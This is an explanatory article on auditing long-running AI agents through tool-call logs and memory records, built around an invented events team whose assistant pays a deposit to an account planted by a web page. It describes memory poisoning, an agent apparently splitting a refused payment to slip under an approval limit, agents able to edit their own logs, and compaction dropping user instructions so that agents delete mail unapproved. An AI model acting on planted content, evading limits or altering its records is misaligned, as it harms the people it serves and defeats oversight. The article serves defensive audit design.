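# Auditing shared memory and tool-call logs in long-running AI agent sessions

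## What a long agent session leaves behind, and what an audit must establish

An AI agent combines a large language model with a program that executes the model's tool calls, which are requests to do things like run a command, query a database, send a message or edit a file. Early agents handled one request and then started afresh. Many now work for hours or days, keep notes in memory between tasks, and share those notes among several people or with other agents. When such an agent does something unexpected, auditors have to work out from the records what it did and why. Most of their evidence comes from the log of tool calls and the history of what the agent's memory held at each moment.

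### How an agent works

The model only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else, including assembling the prompt, running tool calls, and reading and writing memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the updated prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no further tool call, and one user request can take hundreds of calls.

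Every tool call passes through the harness, so ordinary code can record it as it happens, without relying on the model's account of what it did. The prompt keeps growing during the session, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the accumulated prompt with a shorter list of items that represents it. After that, the prompt is no longer a full record of what happened and may lack something the auditor needs.

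### Where the state lives

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides what an agent reads and writes into four stores. In an invented but ordinary case, a six-person events team uses one assistant through the team chat for two months to find venues, keep the budget sheet and pay deposits.

The working context is the text the model can see at a given step. When Tom asks which venues are still unpaid, the context contains his question, the tool descriptions, a few recalled notes and some rows from the budget sheet. The session history is the full transcript of one session (one continuous run of the agent), including text that compaction has removed from the working context. Persistent memory is information the agent can recall in later sessions. In week one, Maria, who runs the team, told the assistant that any payment above €2,000 needs her approval,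 and the assistant stored the rule. This memory is also shared memory, because the sessions of all six colleagues read and write the same store. The outside environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the budget sheet, the mailbox and the bank account.

The working context disappears when the session ends, but a deposit that has left the bank stays gone even if data is deleted elsewhere. The agent can change the environment and its own persistent memory, and a rollback, which returns a session to an earlier point, removes the end of the session history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore conclude that the harness must keep current approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

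Some commercial systems already store the transcript separately from the model's view of it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with an append-only log, called "the session", where events can be added but not changed. The log sits outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log holds every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run. That is the vendor's own description, and it concerns a single run. An auditor who finds a recalled note in the log for week five still has to find the earlier run that produced it.

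### Why checking one session at a time fails

In week two, Priya asks the assistant to summarise a venue's website. A line on the page states that deposits now go to a new account, and the assistant stores this among its supplier details. In week five, Tom asks it to pay the outstanding deposits. The assistant retrieves the note and sends the money to the wrong account. Tom's session looks in order because a real colleague made the request, he was allowed to use the payment tool, and the amount was below Maria's limit. Priya's session contains a summary but no payment.

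*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose stored state outlasts a task, explains why checking the prompt and tool permissions is not enough for such agents. If an agent resets between tasks, a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough to show good behaviour, because nothing from the past can affect the present. When state carries over, it can shape or even authorise the next action, and filtering the current prompt does not help. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative", meaning that the agent reuses something that passed through one conversation as though it were established knowledge.

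Researchers have produced the sequence in experiments. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page and saved the instructions hidden in it. The agent later recalled those instructions on other websites, and they got past its permission checks. *MemHarmBench* (2026) concerns attacks in which the later task still looks successful because the agent delivers what the user asked for with one detail changed. By then, the original source is long gone.

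The problem can arise without an attacker. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) describes a user who has an agent note the date of an appointment in one session and mentions a booking code in another. Later the agent comes across a public directory that lists the code under a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single session reveals anything sensitive, so a reviewer who checked each entry as the agent wrote it would have approved them all, but together the entries link the user to the clinic and the date. The study ran six memory systems with the same answering model and observed such inferences in all of them.

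A check is more likely to succeed when the agent retrieves an entry. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents after they had accumulated growing amounts of harmless memory. By the paper's definition, a violation is caused by memory only if the agent first retrieved a contaminating entry, so a monitor can look for such entries before the agent responds. In week five, such a monitor would have had access to the note about the bank account, but it could have recognised the problem only if the entry still recorded its source.

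### What the agent stores

The harm a bad entry can do depends partly on the kind of entry. Ding and colleagues catalogue many kinds, and these are the main ones for an assistant like the events team's.

| Kind of entry | Example | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The Riverside Hall seats 200 | It becomes outdated or conflicts with another entry |
| Preference | Tom wants confirmations by text message | It spreads to people or tasks outside its purpose |
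| Learned procedure | The steps that worked for booking a caterer | The agent repeats them after circumstances have changed |
| Open task | Chase the florist's quote by Friday | The agent resumes work that somebody has cancelled |
| Permission | Payments up to €2,000 without Maria's approval | It outlives the consent behind it |

A fact is an input to the model's decisions, a procedure is something the agent runs, and a permission determines what it may run. The boundaries between them can shift with use. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that, over many turns, becomes permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. Once the agent has made a payment, sent a message or deleted a file, that action is outside its control. The survey treats such actions as external commitments that must stay traceable to the entries behind them.

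The survey proposes recording each entry as *s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩. Here *v* is the content, *a* is the authority that lets it influence an action, and *c* is its scope, which covers the users, tools, times and groups for which the agent may use it. The rule for revising it is *m*, and *p* is the chain of sources and transformations behind it. The remaining fields are *r*, which links it to the decisions it influenced; *k*, its type, such as evidence, preference or skill; and *τ*, a timestamp. According to the survey, most memory systems represent only *v* explicitly. In such a system, the note about the bank account would be a line of text with a number in it, and an auditor could not see that it came from a web page and not from Maria.

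### The questions an audit must answer

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) starts with a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. A defensible finding about such a case has five parts, which the paper writes as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is the verdict on whether the action complied with a stated policy, *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is the guarantee that protects the record against alteration. (The letters *s*, *c* and *r* have different meanings in the memory record.) If any part is missing, the finding is incomplete or untrustworthy.

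Auditors can easily underrate the context of an action. Suppose a log records a database query and then an email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent reworded it and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. The auditor then cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a way around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also point out that checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the rule was followed, it was broken, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If payments require approval but the log has no field for approvals, logging more payments won't show whether the agent broke the rule.

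The last of these five parts is a verdict on an action. Persistent memory adds a further duty, which Ding and colleagues call temporal accountability. The system should be able to record what information it held, when it held it and why it acted, and it should let people find and repair state that later proves contaminated. Together, the two accounts give the following questions about Tom's payment.

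- What did the agent do? The answer needs the exact call, with amount and account number, and the bank's response.
- Which agent acted, and for whom? The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Tom requested the payment, but the note dates from a session with Priya.
- What information did it act on? This means the note as it stood in week five, and its source.
- Whose permission covered the action? Maria's rule covered the amount. Nobody had approved a change of account.
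- Is the record complete, and has anybody altered it?
- What needs repair? Besides the payment there is the note itself, any summary that absorbed it, and any other deposit the agent paid on the strength of it.

### Audit log, chat history, debugging trace and lineage

Running an agent produces many records, most of them for purposes other than auditing. A chat history contains the messages between people and the agent. It typically omits tool results and memory reads and writes, and any explanation in it is the model's own. A debugging trace is more detailed, recording timings, errors and individual calls to help engineers find faults. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that such traces show events but leave reviewers to work out which actions and checks matter for a particular conclusion.

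An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps as evidence, in a store the agent cannot change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one as a ledger that reveals tampering and gives developers, auditors and regulators the same evidence. The paper leaves it to future studies to examine how these groups would use the ledger in practice.

Lineage is the recorded chain from a memory entry or an action back to its sources, and a log in time order does not supply it. If the agent read a web page at 10:02 and wrote a note at 10:03, the note may still have come from another source. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing agent behaviour, leaves time order out of its list of relations between records.

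An experiment by Shah and Kathrotia gives some idea of how much lineage adds. They examined 240 multi-step agent runs, half of them with a planted fault, such as an old approval that the agent reused after a rollback. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Full records of what crossed between the stores revealed 98.3% and identified the exact step at fault equally often. Without the lineage fields, the correct step was identified only 48.3% of the time. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them, so the results don't estimate detection rates in ordinary use, but they do show that whole classes of fault leave no usable trace in a log of tool calls.

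### Influence and justification

Even complete lineage does not establish whether the information behind an action was a good reason for it. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support. An item influenced a step if the step would have come out differently without it, and testing this usually takes a rerun without the item or tracking the flow of data. An item supports a step if its content justifies the step, which a reader judges by comparing the two.

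The note about the new account influenced the payment but did not justify it, because text on a website cannot authorize a change to where the team sends its money. A signed contract in the team's shared folder gave the correct account number and would have justified a payment to that account instead, but it had no influence because the agent never opened it. An auditor who looks only for influence will find what else needs repair but won't learn whether the agent should have paid. One who looks only for supporting evidence may find the contract, conclude that the deposit was due, and miss the poisoned note.

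The available evidence also varies in strength. The harness can record directly that the agent retrieved a note before making a call, but a model or a person normally has to infer afterwards whether the note changed the outcome. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's own statement of its reasons as the weakest source, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

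### What research has covered

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent state, nearly all from 2023 to 2026, by which stages in the life of stored information they cover. A work can count under several stages. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, audit in 88, forgetting in 66, and rollback, which here means undoing the decisions that a bad entry caused, in only 27. The survey also tracks six properties of stored state, of which authority is the rarest, appearing in 72 works. No work in the corpus reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it takes.

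The survey presents its corpus as a scoped map, not a census. The coding is good but not exact. In a blind sample of 236 works, agreement between two coders was 0.82 on stages and 0.74 on properties. Most of the search rounds targeted the literature on governing memory, which makes it less likely that the survey simply missed it. Those rounds raised that literature's share of the corpus from about a sixth to about a third, but the imbalance remained. The imbalance does seem to be shrinking, since the share of works that touch forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% to 46% over the period, although the 2026 portion is incomplete and consists largely of preprints.

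A different objection is that the imbalance is sensible. Much agent memory is disposable, and many agents serve one trusted user, so elaborate permissions and undo functions might not be worth adding. Ding and colleagues accept this where state really is short-lived, but they answer that credentials, lasting preferences and open commitments persist and have consequences, so leaving them ungoverned is a design choice made without justification.

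Wang and colleagues reached similar findings with a different method, following citations from fifteen starting works to build a corpus of 71. They found no benchmark in the corpus that tests the complete chain from source to action, and few reports of logs that reveal tampering. They had no independent second coder, and they too caution that work missing from their tables may still exist.

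## Recording tool calls: which fields, and at which point in the system

If the events team's harness logged Tom's payment as "payment sent, 10:42", an auditor could confirm that money left the bank but could answer almost none of the other questions. A usable record has about a dozen fields, and the harness has to write a record for every call the model requests, including the calls it blocks.

### The fields of a usable record

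The table shows two calls from Tom's session in week five. The assistant pays the deposit for the Riverside Hall, then tries to pay a caterer more than Maria's €2,000 limit, and the harness blocks the second payment.

| Field | Question it answers | Permitted call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and step | Where in the run did this happen, and is a step missing? | Session 518, step 14 | Session 518, step 17 |
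| Call ID and parent | What started this call? | Call 14, from Tom's request R1 | Call 17, from Tom's request R1 |
| Harness time | When did it happen? | Checked 10:42:07, finished 10:42:09 | Checked 10:43:30, never started |
| Acting agent | Which agent acted? | Events assistant 2.3, with its model version | Events assistant 2.3, with its model version |
| Principal | For whom? | Tom | Tom |
| Tool and version | What did the agent use? | Payment tool 1.4 | Payment tool 1.4 |
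| Arguments | What exactly did it request? | €1,800 to Riverside Hall, account ending 7731 | €2,600 to Alder Catering, account ending 0952 |
| Inputs relied on | What information did it act on? | Budget sheet, row 12; memory note 212, from a web page read in Priya's session | Budget sheet, row 15; the caterer's invoice |
| Permission used | Whose permission covered it? | Maria's rule P3, payments up to €2,000 | None: P3 does not reach this amount |
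| Outcome | Did the call run? | Success | Denied, over the limit |
| Result | What came back? | Bank reference B-90417 | None, because the harness sent nothing |

The time has to come from the harness's clock, because a time the model writes is generated text and could be wrong. The principal needs its own field because six colleagues share the assistant, so the assistant's name alone does not tell an auditor who wanted the payment.

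Tools need versions because they can change while keeping their names. If an update made a payment tool send money immediately instead of queuing it for review, identical calls before and after it would have different effects. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends versioning tool descriptions, prompts and safety policies so that each change can be traced to a person and a time.

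Arguments and results are the most informative fields and often the most sensitive, so some logs contain only a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. An auditor who has an account number from a bank statement and knows the other arguments can confirm a suspected call by hashing them and comparing the result with the log, but they can't read the account number from the hash. Somebody therefore has to keep the full text as well, even if few people may open it.

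The inputs field is the hardest to fill. The harness could list everything in the working context, but in a long session that might mean hundreds of items. It can produce a shorter list by matching text. For example, the account number ending in 7731 appears in memory note 212 and nowhere else in the context, so it almost certainly came from there. Matching fails when the model rewords or calculates something. Even a correct match is only what Wang and colleagues call a candidate link, with no record that the source supports the action. An auditor can also use the list to find skipped checks. If the harness logs every document the agent opens and the contract is missing from the list, the assistant never checked the account number against it.

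The permission field should identify a specific rule or approval. An entry such as "Rule P3, payments up to €2,000" would let an auditor see that the rule doesn't specify an account, a problem that "Tom may use the payment tool" would hide, even though it is true.

### Refused calls, and when to write the record

Suppose that, after the refusal, the assistant makes two payments of €1,300 to Alder Catering. Each is below the limit, and they would look like ordinary instalments if the log left out the refused call. Seeing that call gives the auditor a reason to ask whether the assistant split the payment to get around Maria's rule.

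*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, distinguishes five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denial by a policy check, and escalation to a person or a more senior agent. Timeouts need particular care because an action such as a payment may still have gone through even though the caller stopped waiting, and a log that records only success or failure would obscure this.

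The proposal also has a field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. A log written entirely afterwards cannot prove that anything checked a payment before it went out. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires two records for any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent, one of the decision to allow the action and one of its result. The overhead looks modest. By the draft's own estimates, fingerprinting and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, and an agent that writes 10,000 records a day produces 10 to 20 megabytes. Those figures assume that the records hold hashes, and full arguments and results would take more space.

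The format uses "success" both in records made before the action, where it means that the system allowed the call to proceed, and in records made afterwards, where it means that the call worked. An auditor who counts successes without checking the timing field will count some payments twice and include others that were never made. Separate values for "allowed" and "succeeded" would avoid this.

### Six places to make the record

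Many harnesses call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A tool server publishes a list of its tools, receives calls from the harness and returns results. Because every server uses the same format, an organisation can put a single program, called a gateway, in front of all of them to check and record each call before passing it on.

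The gateway is one of six places where an organisation can record what an agent does.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Whatever its developer chose to log, often with useful detail | Any step without a logging instruction | The developer, and the agent if it can write to the file |
| Harness | Each requested call, its context, refusals and returned results | What a script does once it is running | The harness's operator, and the agent if it can reach the log's files |
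| Gateway | Each request and reply that passes through, and calls it blocks | Connections that bypass it, calls the harness refused, and the model's context | The gateway's operator |
| Called service | What actually took effect | The agent's inputs, and the person behind a shared login | The service's operator |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The purpose of the activity, and effects on other machines | The machine's administrator, and an agent with the same rights |
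| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the calls it requested | Whether the harness ran those calls | The provider |

The record of a single call can differ greatly between these positions. If the assistant writes a script that emails forty guests, the harness records one call to run a script. The operating system records the network connections, and the mail service records forty messages with their recipients. If the script contacts the mail service directly, the gateway records nothing.

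The harness is the best single place to record tool calls because it alone handles the request, the permission check, the context and the result. Its main weakness is that many agents can run commands on the machine that hosts it, and so may be able to edit the log. The harness should therefore send each record immediately to a store on another machine.

Sharif's draft defines five trust levels based on how thoroughly an agent's identity is checked, and allows agents to write their own records only at the lowest two. At higher levels, a gateway or another separate component should write them. Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to leave anything out. This guards against a misbehaving agent, but a company that runs both the agent and the gateway can still alter or withhold the record.

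*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction. In its example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records from all three agents, the traveller cannot tell which one made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

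The events team could do something similar by comparing the harness log with the bank statement. Every successful payment in the log should have a bank reference that appears on the statement, and every payment made with the assistant's login should appear in the log. If a payment appears only on the statement, either it bypassed the harness or the harness lost the record.

### Why the model's own account is not enough

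When asked what it did, the assistant generates a new answer from whatever its working context contains at that moment. This is quicker than reading logs, but the answer can be wrong. Compaction may have removed the payment from the context. After an attack through a web page, the context may still include the attacker's instructions, which can distort the explanation as easily as they distorted the payment. The model can also describe a call as completed when the harness refused it.

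Logging code inside the agent is more reliable than the model's recollection, but the agent is still recording itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that such records can be useful for monitoring but cannot by themselves give a third party proof that the agent's operator couldn't later deny.

An agent's self-reported values can also enter a log that a separate component writes. Sharif's format has optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. In the draft's example, a gateway records a payment approval with a confidence of 0.97 and two alternatives considered. A gateway that only handles messages cannot observe either number, so both must have come from the agent.

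TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists the model's reasoning among the things to log. Reasoning is worth keeping because it can help investigators decide where to look. But the log should label it as the agent's statement and take the action, time and outcome from the harness or the service.

### OpenTelemetry

Tool-call records have no settled standard. The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can also identify the operation that started it. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defined one type of span for calling a model and another for running a tool.

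The conventions require only the operation's name in every tool span, such as "execute tool", plus an error type if the operation failed. They recommend including the tool's name, description and call ID. Developers have to opt in to recording arguments and results, so a log can follow the conventions without showing an auditor which account a payment went to. The tool span has no field for the principal, the approval or the tool's version.

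These defaults suit the format's purpose, since prompts and outputs are large and often private, and engineers can usually find slow or failing operations without them. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting a reference in the span. This would suit auditors too, but the document still lists a common format for those references as future work.

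Logs can also miss some tool calls. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add records by hand for calls that automatic instrumentation misses. Monitoring systems may also keep only a sample of spans to save space. Sampling is reasonable for measuring average speed, but an auditor cannot distinguish a discarded record from a call that never happened. An organisation that builds its audit log on OpenTelemetry's conventions should therefore turn off sampling for tool calls and turn on the recording of arguments and results.

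The field names are still changing. According to the version history in Greptime (2026), every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. Older software still uses the old names by default, so a search for the new provider field can silently miss part of a log. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, as announced in *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

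### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif designed *Agent Audit Trail* for auditing from the start. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the earlier version, from March, lists it as an individual submission that no IETF working stream had adopted.

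The draft requires twelve fields, including the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and a hash of the previous record. Refusals can include codes for reasons such as a missing capability or a revoked agent. The draft has no code for a missing approval or an exceeded limit, though users may add their own. No field, mandatory or optional, identifies the principal. The records contain hashes of arguments and results, so an organisation that wants the full text must store it in a separate system.

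The draft's worked example, a £500 transfer, shows how easily such records go wrong. The record for a sanctions check is labelled "pre-execution" but includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. The approval record contains a policy reference and the amount, but no payee and no hash of the payment's arguments. The payment record points back to that approval, so an auditor can establish that somebody or something approved a £500 payment, but not that the approval covered this recipient, which is the detail that matters in the events team's case. Including a hash of the exact arguments in the approval would let the auditor check this. The example contains no refused call.

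### What products export

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud systems, sends its log to a monitoring resource in the customer's Azure account. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event, including tool calls, model calls, handoffs between agents and approval decisions. Each tool call produces a start event and an end event with the same call ID. The start event contains the full arguments and the end event the result, so this log shows more about a call than OpenTelemetry's defaults or Sharif's hashes.

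The documentation covers permission in less detail. The product logs an event when a person approves or rejects a proposed action, but the documentation does not list that event's fields or explain how to match it to a tool call. None of the nine event types is specifically for calls that an automatic rule blocked. The documentation's sample query for tool use selects only start events, so an auditor has to pair them with end events to find out which calls finished.

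Anthropic says its hosted agent service also keeps the full content. The next table compares the three formats whose fields the documentation lists.

| Field | OpenTelemetry tool span | Sharif's draft | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and result | Opt-in | Hashes | Full text |
| Tool version | No field | Optional | None listed |
| Principal | No field | No field | None listed |
| Inputs relied on | Optional document list in a separate retrieval span | Optional hash of the input | None listed |
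| Approval | No field | Reference to the approving record | Separate event, fields not listed |
| Refused call | No specific value | "Denied", with optional reasons | Event when a person rejects an action |

All three formats describe the call better than they describe the person behind it, the information it was based on or the permission it used. An organisation that adopts one of them will need to add fields for these. Shah and Kathrotia's experiment suggests that logging the call alone in more detail does not make up for their absence.

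### Keeping a call connected to its cause

In a short session with one agent, an auditor can often guess why the agent made a tool call by reading the steps before it. This method fails in long sessions for several reasons.

The assistant might start one sub-agent to pay venues and another to pay caterers at the same time. In the log, a caterer payment may then directly follow a message about a venue, so each call needs the ID of the request or agent that started it. Microsoft's events carry one ID for the whole request and another for the parent operation, which lets an auditor rebuild the tree of operations. The documentation for an MCP software package, pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), describes how this can extend to outside tools by putting the trace ID inside the MCP message, so that records from the harness and the tool server join into one trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider existing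 trace IDs a good basis but want them to also carry the agent's identity, its principal and its current authority.

OpenTelemetry uses "parent" for the operation that started the current one, while Sharif's draft uses it for the previous record in the session, whatever that record was about. An auditor who combines logs and treats the two as equivalent will infer causal links that do not exist. The draft forbids branches within a session, so each parallel path needs its own session, and the record that hands over the work must refer to the new session. The fields listed for that record do not include a session ID, so implementers have to invent a field for it.

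Retries can also make the log ambiguous. Suppose the harness sends a payment request, gets no response for thirty seconds and sends it again. If the bank processed both requests, the team has paid twice. If the log gives the attempts unrelated IDs, they look like two separate decisions to pay. Each attempt should have its own call ID, and both should share a request ID, with a count of attempts. If the harness also sends the request ID to the bank, the bank can recognise the repeat and ignore it. An auditor can confirm whether a timed-out payment went through only by checking the bank's record.

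A crash can leave the same uncertainty. If the harness stops after sending a deposit payment but before recording the result, the resumed session contains only the decision to pay. Sharif requires a recovery record that marks the gap. A carefully designed harness would then check with the bank before continuing, because repeating the call could pay the deposit twice and skipping it could leave it unpaid.

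The uses of each approval need to be counted separately. Suppose Maria approves one payment of €2,600 to the caterer, recorded as approval A7. The assistant makes the payment, and somebody later rolls the session back to fix an unrelated mistake. The session history now shows A7 as unused, so the assistant pays again. Both payments cite a genuine approval for the right amount and recipient, so checking them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

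Auditors can detect an overused approval by counting the requests that cite it. Each approval record should include the number of uses permitted, and each call record should identify the approval used. If more distinct requests succeeded, or may have succeeded, under an approval than it permits, somebody needs to investigate. A7 permits one use, but two such requests cite it. A request that timed out counts as a use until the bank confirms that no money moved.

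The harness can run the same check before it acts if the count is stored outside the session history, where a rollback cannot reset it. It also has to reserve the use before it sends the payment. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both find A7 unused and pay twice. None of the three formats has a documented field for the permitted number of uses. An auditor can count the uses afterwards with Sharif's reference from a call to its approving record, but the limit has to come from the approval.

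## Recording how memory is written, summarised and recalled

The record of Tom's payment lists memory note 212 as its source. This helps only if an auditor can find out what the note contained at 10:42 that morning. Suppose Priya spots the wrong account number in the note a week later and has the assistant correct it. The account that received the money then no longer appears anywhere in memory, so an auditor with only the tool-call log and the current memory might conclude that the model made the number up.

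Memory can also change, or drop out of the model's context, without any tool call. A harness may load stored notes into the prompt before the model runs, extract new notes after a session ends and merge old ones in the background. Compaction needs no tool call either. Suppose Tom says early in a long session, "Don't pay the florist until I've seen the final quote", and a later summary omits this. If the assistant then pays the florist, the payment will look ordinary in the tool-call log, because Tom asked it to clear the outstanding bills and the amount was under Maria's limit.

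Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to write a record whenever information moves between the working context, the session history, persistent memory and the outside world. The table covers the events that affect memory and follows their scheme, except for the deletion row, which draws on an evaluation protocol by Ding and colleagues.

| Event | Typical failure | Smallest record that reveals it |
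|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent stores unchecked content as established fact | Exact text, source, writer, and what the source was entitled to permit |
| Recall | An outdated or irrelevant entry shapes an action | ID and version of every entry placed in the prompt |
| Compaction | The summary omits an instruction that still applies | Text before and after, with a list of instructions kept and dropped |
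| Consolidation | A merged entry loses the limits of its source | IDs of the source entries, new text, and permissions before and after |
| Deletion | A copy survives in a summary or search index | ID, time, requester, and entries derived from the deleted one |
| Restoration | Part of the system keeps the later state | IDs of everything restored, and outside actions that still stand |

### Writes and recalls

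The write record has to show who or what prompted each write, because often it wasn't the user. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them on its own, without the user's authorisation. An auditor who finds an unexplained entry in such a store shouldn't assume that somebody asked for it.

The harness also has to attach the source itself when a tool returns its result, because text on a web page can include false information about its origin. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line of false source information caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this weakness.

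Some designs add an approval step. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, can send writes, deletions and merges to a reviewer with a comparison of the old and new content. Its reference interface can also start approving a type of change automatically after enough consistent decisions. It logs these approvals too, but an auditor needs to be able to distinguish them from a person's decisions.

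By default, *memorywire* requires no approval for recalls but logs every one, so a bulk extraction of memory at least shows up afterwards. The log also needs to show which entries were returned and which reached the prompt. If a memory system returns ten entries and the harness puts three in the prompt, only those three could have influenced the model. The other seven are still worth recording by ID, because they can show whether a needed entry was found but left out. If the correct account number was in memory but ranked fourth, the team has a ranking problem, which adding more notes won't fix.

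### Instructions lost in compaction

According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now routinely compact their context well before it is full. This may happen many times in a session that lasts days.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the effects of compaction on an agent that tidied an inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and had tools to list, read and delete mail. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the instruction.

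The summary omitted the instruction in another 47 sessions, in which the agent deleted nothing. An auditor who looked only for bad outcomes would have missed all 47. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions, so keeping an instruction in context does not guarantee that the agent follows it.

The same team built a larger test suite, ConPACT. It inserts one of 15 constraints into a long history of chat, tool use or web research, compacts the history, and has a model judge whether the summary still contains the constraint. There are 50 histories of each kind, each about 100,000 tokens long, which gives 750 tests per kind. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints. Two methods that don't use a language model to write summaries kept almost none. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes less important words.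 When the team tested GPT-5.4-mini on longer histories, the share of constraints it kept ranged from 98% down to 6.7%.

The 17% figure depends heavily on how the test is set up. In the standard test, the constraint sits in the first message, and the chat and tool-use histories are separate conversations stitched together. With only 10,000 tokens of tool use, retention reached about 90%. A more natural test used 126 constraints that people had written in software issue reports, along with the records of coding agents that resolved those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. In the main suite, instructions about how to work were retained least often, and marking a constraint as important helped only somewhat.

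Most of these compactors used fairly small models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier models with contexts of a million tokens and found that task scores barely changed when the harness forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Rules still disappeared more often as compactions accumulated. In real coding sessions, compaction lost process instructions and exclusions such as "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. A team that measures only task completion would probably not notice these losses.

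*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between two cases in which an agent may break a rule. In one, the model gives the rule too little weight because the context is long, and in the other, compaction has deleted the rule. The agent's behaviour can be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ, and an auditor can tell the cases apart only from a record of what the model could see. The paper also describes an attack that steers compaction into deleting a legitimate rule.

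A compaction record should include the summary, the full text it replaced, and the constraints in force before and after. Ordinary code can check whether account numbers and other identifiers are still in the summary. Checking whether a reworded constraint still means the same thing requires a model, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging that model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can review its judgement.

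Wang and colleagues tested using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to produce the list of constraints. The model reads only the user's messages and keeps a running list, which the harness appends to each summary. Retention rose above 90% for all three kinds of history. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied with the constraint rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Auditors can also use the list as evidence of which instructions applied at each compaction.

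The auditor needs the full text to be saved, but saving it may not help the agent much. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that writing the earlier context to a file did not consistently beat ordinary summaries.

### Authority lost in consolidation

Consolidation merges or rewrites stored entries. "The venue's website says deposits go to account 7731" might become "Deposits go to account 7731". The new version makes the same claim but omits the source, so a reader can no longer tell that nobody with authority confirmed it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They propose storing an authority label with each entry to record what its source was entitled to permit.

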